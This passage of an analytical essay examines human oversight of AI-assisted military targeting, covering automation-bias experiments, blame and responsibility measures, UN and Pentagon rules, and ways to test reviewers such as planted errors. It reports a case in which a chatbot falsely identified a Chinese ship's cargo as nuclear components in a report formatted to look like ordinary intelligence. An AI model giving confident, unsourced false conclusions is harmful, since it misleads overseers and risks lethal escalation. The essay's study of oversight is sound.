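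We can't tell how much of the shift the advice caused, because every cadet received it. Someone asked the same question three times may reconsider without any advice, or assume that the researcher wants a different answer. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) shows that a question can affect later judgements by itself. In the experiment, 192 people, 43 of them students at a graduate school for military officers, looked at images that a simulated AI had labelled. Some had to say whether they agreed with the AI, while the others only acknowledged its advice. Those who had given an opinion said they would be more willing to leave such decisions to the AI in future, although it was right only 48% of the time.

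"Agree" and "disagree" buttons on an approval screen are meant to make the reviewer think, but they may also increase unwarranted trust in the machine. Humr and Canan measured only what people said they would do, so the effect on real approvals is unknown.

Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first recommendation, 16 later returned to their original choice, so most of this group did not permanently adopt the first adviser's priorities. Their final choices may mostly reflect whichever consideration they heard last. Tossell and colleagues could not test this because they always gave the two recommendations in the same order. They suggest that software should present competing values at the same time, which seems sensible if the latest prompt has the most influence.

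The dilemma has no agreed answer, so a change of mind is not an error. It may show that a cadet listened to a good argument. It is more worrying if a bad argument would have moved him just as much. An experiment could test this by giving some cadets a recommendation with a weak or irrelevant reason.

Long reliance on such advice could also cause moral deskilling, in which people become worse at moral judgement because they no longer practise it. Salatino and colleagues cite research which found that cockpit automation eroded airline pilots' manual flying skills. Moral judgement may not decline in the same way, since officers also practise it when they discipline soldiers or discuss a plan. The three-month course can't show whether deskilling occurs, because Tossell and colleagues did not test cadets' moral judgement beforehand and had no group that worked without an assistant. A proper test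 would be to train some cadets with advice and others without it, then have all of them judge new cases unaided.

### Who gets the blame

The person who approved a strike may feel only partly responsible for it but still take most of the blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the operator nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

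The school strike at Minab shows how the person nearest to an attack could take the blame for it. Several failures may have contributed, and the people involved worked in different places over several years. Whoever approved the target is much easier to identify. But the nearest person does not always take the blame. The captain of the Vincennes kept the support of his superiors, who mainly blamed Iran.

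Public reactions may also discourage people from stopping a strike. In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), survey participants judged a decision to launch a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or to cancel the strike, risking a terrorist attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reports that participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed an AI about equally for either. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see the pilot as part of a social structure but are less inclined to see an AI that way.

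This is the reverse of the pattern that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If an officer expects colleagues to react as the survey's respondents did, approving the software's recommendation will feel safer than rejecting it. However, the pilot in the survey did not overrule a machine, and it is not yet known whether people would judge an officer who did so in the same way.

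Gall and Stanton studied how much blame people accept. Their 31 participants, recruited through Facebook, guided aircraft past a danger zone with help from six AI teammates. Three teammates looked human and three looked like machines, and each wore one, two or three stars to show its rank. Participants had two stars, so a teammate could be their subordinate, equal or superior. All six teammates made the same share of errors.

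Participants trusted human-like and low-ranking teammates more and accepted more of the blame when the team failed. Gall and Stanton had expected people to follow a human-like superior most readily, as soldiers might follow an officer. The stars that showed rank carried no real authority, so the result may not hold in an army. The human-like teammates also greeted participants aloud while the others stayed silent, so the voice may have mattered as much as the face. Even so, a manufacturer might be able to make operators take more blame for failures just by changing a picture on the screen.

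### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

Neither feelings nor blame show how much a person contributed. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, have proposed a measure of causal responsibility based on information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for the person to settle once the machine's output is known:

human share = H(outcome | machine's output) / H(outcome)

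H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two outcomes, one of which has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose software marks half of all vehicles as targets. A reviewer attacks 90% of the vehicles it marks and 10% of those it doesn't. He attacks half of all vehicles, so the uncertainty about the outcome, H(outcome), is 1 bit. If we know what the software said, we can predict his decision with 90% accuracy, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. His share is therefore 47%. The table gives the result for other reviewers, again assuming that they overrule the software equally often whether or not it marks a vehicle.

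| Decisions that match the software's answer | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 100% |

The measure distinguishes having authority from using it. A reviewer who approves everything has a share of zero, even if every missile launch requires his signature. Holbrook's online participants changed their answer in 67% of disagreements with a robot that gave random advice. They ended up with the robot's answer about 84% of the time, which by this measure gives them a share of about 64%.

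The share does not measure how good a reviewer's judgement is. The reviewer in the last row has a high share but could be tossing a coin, and a careful reviewer can have a low one. If the software is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects every error and changes nothing else will depart from it in 1% of cases, so his share is 8%. A reviewer who reverses 1% of its answers at random has the same share, although he catches almost none of its errors. To tell them apart, we need to know which answers they changed.

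The formula also counts agreement as the machine's contribution, even if the person would have made the same decision alone. The results of *Fire! Do Not Fire!* show that this can be misleading. When cadets received recommendations, they chose the option with the lowest expected losses 95.8% of the time, which gives a human share of about 25%. When the software only marked the danger zone, they still chose that option 94.1% of the time. Comparing these decisions with the recommendations the software would have given produces a human share of 32%, even though the cadets never saw those recommendations. The measure therefore shows what a person adds to the machine's output, but it doesn't show how much the machine influenced the person.

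The calculation also needs a long record made under stable conditions, because the old probabilities may no longer apply if the enemy changes its vehicles or the manufacturer updates the software. The result is a reviewer's average share of responsibility over many decisions, which can't establish who was responsible for one particular strike. The formula gives a school and an empty warehouse the same weight.

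An experiment can distinguish reviewers who are influenced by the software from those who simply agree with it. Researchers could give reviewers the same files but randomly show some the software's answer, others the opposite answer and the rest no answer. If decisions are the same in all three groups, the software has not influenced the reviewers, however often they agree with it. If decisions vary with the answer shown, the size of the difference measures the software's influence, and decisions on files shown with a wrong answer indicate how often a reviewer would have stopped a mistake.

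## Designing human oversight

An armed force could test its own reviewers in this way to learn how many mistakes they stop. The main rules on human oversight do not require such tests. They describe the judgement a person should exercise, but not how to check whether the person is exercising it.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The directive covers weapons, so it does not fit Maven well, because Maven recommends targets and leaves the attack to people.

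The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) covers such software too. It is not legally binding, but nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. One provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, asks states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less at risk of automation bias. A state can meet this provision by running a course, even if the course doesn't help people catch more errors.

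The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group worked from 2024 on a draft proposed by its chair, as he recounts in a United Nations transcript. The May 2025 version included a directive to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and objected that the group had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the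 laws of war, welcomed the draft in August but wanted several critical additions.

By the group's last session, in September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey read the phrase more narrowly. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the text allows autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a person can exercise the required judgement hours before the attack. Limits set in the morning can prevent some errors, but the person who set them can't notice that the vehicle the weapon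 selects in the afternoon is a school bus.

In the same session, the chair explained that the deciding factor is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon sold as an aid to gunners would presumably count if it could also select and attack targets by itself.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), so any new international rule is at least two years away. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a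 General Assembly committee resolution, backed by 163 states, that called for negotiating an instrument.

### The Pentagon's drive for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and a memo ordered the department to give its three million staff access to leading models at every classification level, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people used the department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. In the autumn Hegseth announced a new command for drones and AI.

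Some of the time software saves on clerical work could go into checking, so speed and oversight don't have to conflict. But someone has to decide to use the time that way. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that a source familiar with current policy told CNN there is little clear guidance on preventing AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or the military's own troops.

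### A reviewer's error-detection rate

Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. The table compares four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations stopped | Sound nominations stopped | Approved | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 60% of the wrong and 10% of the sound | 6 | 9 | 85 | 4 (4.7%) |
| Stops 20% of the wrong and 10% of the sound | 2 | 9 | 89 | 8 (9.0%) |
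| Stops 15% at random | 1.5 | 13.5 | 85 | 8.5 (10%) |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) |

The first two reviewers approve 85 and 89 nominations, so they would seem about equally careful to an inspector who checked only how often they refuse, but the second approves twice as many wrong strikes. The third approves the same number as the first without reading the files. Neither a human signature nor the refusal rate can therefore show that oversight works. An armed force needs to measure what share of wrong nominations its reviewers reject and what share of sound ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

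Measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches requires many known errors. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%.

Each of the following measures should be judged by what it does to these two rates and what it costs in time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers have to record their own answers before seeing the machine's, they can't simply adopt its answers, and any disagreement becomes visible. This measure is plausible, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence for it, because the experiments on machine advice differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of answering first. Researchers could easily test this with the West Point task by showing a random half of the cadets the recommendation from the start.

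Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants answered first and still often deferred to the robot once the images were gone, so reviewers should be able to reopen the images after a disagreement. Reviewers who have committed to an answer may also defend it against a good correction.

In a targeting queue, the reviewer also knows the software's recommendation before he opens the file, even if it is hidden, because the queue contains only sites the software nominated. Mixing in sites it did not nominate would fix this. If half the files showed ordinary buildings, the reviewer could no longer safely assume that a file showed a target. He would have twice as many files to read, but a force could limit the extra work by doing this only for buildings in towns, where a mistake is likely to kill the most people.

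### Showing reliability for the case at hand

A single accuracy figure doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose the software is right about 95% of vehicles in open country and 70% of buildings whose newest image is several years old. If 80 of the 100 nominations are vehicles and 20 are buildings, its overall accuracy is 90%, with four errors among the vehicles and six among the buildings. A reviewer who sees "90%" on every file has no reason to check the buildings more closely. If he sees the separate figures, he can spend most of his time on the 20 building files, which contain more than half of the errors.

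People don't necessarily use such information, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants gained nothing from it. Giving reviewers a rule, such as to order a new image whenever the figure is below 80%, might work better than leaving them to weigh the number. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army research psychologist Michael Hay argues that the Army should test how confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators affect soldiers' decisions.

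The developer needs many examples with known answers to calculate accuracy for each kind of case, and few are available from war. The accuracy figure can also be wrong for the same reason as the recommendation. If a database lists a school as a barracks, software that relies on the database may misidentify the school and display a high confidence level.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the machine's reasons for a recommendation so that the reviewer can check whether they are sound. The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues show that results so far are mixed, but neither compared how well reviewers rejected wrong targets.

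Explanations take time to read, and the people who most need them may skip them. Hay cites a study in which people who relied too heavily on AI spent less time evaluating its explanations. The War on the Rocks commentary adds that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A fluent explanation may also make an error more convincing.

Tracing a claim to its sources is a more modest aim and probably a more useful one. The reviewer would see which document or image supports each claim, how old it is and whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. He could then check one decisive fact without understanding how the model works. Investigators need the same record afterwards. The commentary notes that the review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, which is impossible if software nominates a target in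 a way no one can trace. Human Rights Watch wanted the words "traceable and explainable" restored to the UN text, and they cover both the reviewer's check and the later investigation.

Sources can still mislead. For example, five reports that copy one old entry will look like five independent pieces of evidence unless the display shows that they share an origin.

### Practice with machine failures

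Hay argues that units should practise for AI failures just as they practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails, using exercises in which the AI's output is missing, wrong or manipulated by an enemy. A reviewer who has seen the software label a water tanker as a launcher in an exercise knows to check for that error.

There is little evidence that such practice works for military reviewers. The West Point comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of skill, and Vicente and Matute's participants kept following the AI's mistakes even though most had noticed some. Trainers would therefore need cases with known answers, and new cases after each software update.

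A training course full of AI failures could also teach soldiers to reject good advice. Suppose that after training, a reviewer stops 80% of the wrong nominations in the earlier example, up from 60%, but also stops 40% of the sound ones, up from 10%. He prevents two more wrong strikes but blocks 27 more sound ones. A commander may accept that trade when the targets are buildings in a city but not when they are missile launchers in a desert. He can make that choice only if the trainers report both rates.

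Hay also wants the Army to test soldiers with AI at its combat training centres, for example by comparing a sleep-deprived unit with a rested one. Soldiers would practise using AI under stress, as they do other skills in stress exposure training, and the tests would provide some of the missing experiments on operational stress and machine advice.

### Planted errors

A force can mix nominations it knows are wrong into the daily queue and count how many its reviewers stop. This is the most direct way to measure the error-detection rate. It also gives reviewers feedback they otherwise rarely get and keeps them expecting errors.

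Testing reviewers with planted errors takes time. A reviewer who reads 50 files a day, one of them containing a planted error, needs 100 working days to encounter 100 planted errors. Ten reviewers together need only ten days, but their average result could hide one person who approves everything.

Planted errors also raise the detection rate they are meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If a force tested its reviewers with many planted errors for a month and then stopped, the measured rate would no longer apply. To keep the rate valid, the force would have to keep planting errors and accept that wary reviewers would reject more sound targets.

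The planted files must look real. If every one has a slightly odd reference number, reviewers will learn to spot the number. The files should also resemble the errors that matter. A file that gives a real school an outdated military label is easy to construct, but nobody can plant a type of error that nobody has thought of, so the measured detection rate will probably overstate how often reviewers catch new types. Finally, the system must remove every planted file before it reaches a weapon. A force that isn't certain it can do this should plant errors only in exercises or in copies of old queues.

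### A second reviewer

In the example, the careful reviewer approves 85 nominations, 4 of which are wrong. If an equally careful colleague then reviews those 85 files and makes independent errors, an average of 1.6 wrong nominations remain, but the colleague also rejects about 8 sound ones.

That assumes both reviewers work as hard as they would alone. If each makes less effort because the other is there, and so stops 35% of the errors instead of 60%, 4.2 wrong nominations get through, slightly more than with a single careful reviewer.

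Experiments on NASA flight decks suggest that this danger is real. As Hay describes them, some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with automation followed them more often and talked less before deciding. Both groups had a second pilot, but the automation seems to have replaced some of the conversation in which pilots catch each other's mistakes. The tasks were civilian, so the size of the effect in a targeting team is unknown.

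A second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably from different evidence. One could read the intelligence file while the other sees only recent images and has to say what the building is. This uses more staff and sensor time, and delays the decision until the slower reviewer has finished.

### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. The War on the Rocks commentary relies on this, since a commander who makes a wrong decision risks his career and possibly his liberty. Hay thinks the same incentive can push commanders to defer to the AI, because one who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available.

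How accountability affects an officer's decisions depends on what his superiors punish. If he has to explain every rejection but no approval, he will approve more targets. If he is held accountable only for wrong strikes, he will reject more, including sound targets. Both arrangements mainly change how much evidence he requires before approving a target (his criterion, in signal detection terms), and neither gives him better information. An officer who is held accountable for an outdated database entry he could not check is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

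Holding each person responsible for a step they control would be fairer and probably more useful. The database keeper would be responsible for the age of its entries, the reviewer for opening the newest image, and the commander for the time and staff allowed. But recording these steps can become a formality, so the force would still need to plant errors to test whether the steps help.

### Minimum review time

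Software could block an approval until the file has been open for, say, ten minutes. For 1,000 nominations in a day, that would require about 167 hours of reading. If each person can review attentively for six hours a day, the force needs 28 reviewers, and more once it allows for the rest and shorter watches that tired people need. A large military could staff this, but 28 is more than the 20 or so people in the targeting cell that made Maven famous, so part of the labour the targeting software saves would have to go back into checking.

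Tatasciore and Loft's participants caught more of a machine's errors when they had longer for each decision, which is reasonable evidence that time helps. But a minimum review time keeps the file open without ensuring that the reviewer uses the time to think. A frightened reviewer may still decide early, as Keinan's students did, and a bored one may wait for the time to pass. It is also tempting to shorten the minimum whenever the queue grows, much as a drone operator's nominal capacity rises if he checks each target less.

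Ten minutes may be too long if the target is about to move. A sensible rule would vary the minimum time by target, with the longest times for fixed sites because they won't move during the wait.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case in which most of these checks were missing or came late. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

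A special operations analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The bot combined public information with secret intercepted signals to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document officers trust, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

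The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other". A commander who read it apparently couldn't see that a chatbot had drawn the central conclusion, or easily tell what the manifest and the signals contained from what the chatbot had inferred. If the first page had carried a line such as "cargo identified by a chatbot, not yet checked against the manifest", the obvious next step would have been to check the manifest.

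The claim needed checking even if the tool was good. Suppose one in 100 ships as suspicious as this one carries nuclear components, and the chatbot always detects them but also wrongly reports them for one harmless ship in 100. Only about half of its reports of nuclear components would then be right. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a tool with 99% accuracy can be far too weak a basis for boarding a Chinese vessel.

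The operation was stopped after officials went back to the underlying information. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", a detail that other accounts of CNN's story lack. It is not public how the officials found the error or what checks, if any, the report passed before it circulated. The case is more reassuring if every boarding required someone to re-examine the sources, since the system then had a working final check, though a late one. If the error was caught only because one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report may go through. Preparing a boarding party also takes time, which allowed a second look that might not have been possible before a missile strike.

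The press accounts also rely on anonymous sources and do not identify the cargo or the tool. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated commented. The accounts differ on whether the analyst gave the secret material to the chatbot or the chatbot retrieved it. If the chatbot retrieved it, the analyst may never have read the evidence.

Several sources told CNN that young analysts in particular trust these tools without enough questioning. That is an impression, and the West Point experiment can't test it because it compared young cadets with young civilians, not older officers. One source also said that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. The public has learned of one error that somebody caught, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many went uncaught.

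### The school at Minab

Nobody has established that AI played any role in the error behind the strike on the school at Minab. The false information there was an old entry in a targeting database that people maintained, whereas a chatbot produced the false claim about the ship. Maven included the school site among its recommended targets, but that shows only that the software passed the mistake on. The same entry could have led to the same strike if the targets had been listed on paper.

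A reviewer would have had a much better chance of catching the error if they had been required to identify the building from a recent image before seeing its label. The same is true if their screen had shown when someone last verified the site, or if they could have seen the note that an analyst left in an unconnected tool in 2019. A second reviewer or ten more minutes would have changed little if the file contained nothing newer than the old entry, and a confidence score based on the database might still have been high.

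To address this weakness, Palantir later changed Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The software can flag an inconsistency only if it can search the newer information. Palantir could test it by planting outdated labels on known schools and hospitals and counting how many it flags.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting posts. If he is right, better screens would be of limited help, because people also need the skill and time to check what they are shown.

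### Whether oversight can keep pace

The War on the Rocks commentary concludes that militaries should redesign human oversight because they cannot keep its present form at the speed of AI-assisted targeting. Under its proposal, allied governments would agree now on which judgements must remain human. Software would then support those judgements by finding precedents, flagging how a strike could affect a coalition, and acting as a "live red team" that looks for reasons against each recommendation.

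This kind of red team is worth testing, but it won't necessarily help. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 200 minutes for 100 nominations spends two minutes on each file and stops 6 of the 10 errors. If the red team flags 6 of the wrong nominations and 9 of the sound ones, and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged file, he has 35 seconds for each of the others. If he then stops 90% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the rest, he stops 5.8 in total, slightly fewer than before. If the red team flags 8 of the errors, he can stop about 7.4. The red team therefore has to find errors better than the reviewer already does, which is unlikely if it uses the same data as the software that made the recommendation.

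Some doubt that redesign will be enough. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that people who praise a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's missile warning to be false. The analyst with the chatbot was also a human in the loop. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

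Keating also cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants and was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Giving operators more time would help if they were rushed, but a more careful reviewer would have been working against policy if commanders knowingly accepted an error rate of up to 10%. In that case, scrutiny should fall on the people who set the policy.

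The disagreement narrows once we separate the number of targets from the urgency of each one. More reviewers can check more targets, and a lack of time is a weak excuse when planners choose a fixed site before a war, as with the building at Minab. The sceptics have a better case when a target is about to move or a missile is approaching, because adding staff doesn't extend the time available for a decision.

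An error-detection rate can show whether reviewers would notice a factual mistake, such as a misidentified man or a compound that is now a clinic, but it can't measure how well they handle a contested judgment. The commentary describes a senior commander whom a force could lawfully strike, but who is involved in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave for an unknown place. There is no agreed right answer about whether to strike him, so testers can't plant a wrong one and count how often reviewers catch it. For a fleeting target, a force could measure the error-detection rate by giving reviewers only the 30 seconds they would actually have. If they stop hardly any errors in that time, the attacking commander is in effect relying on the software's accuracy alone, and should decide whether to fire on that basis.
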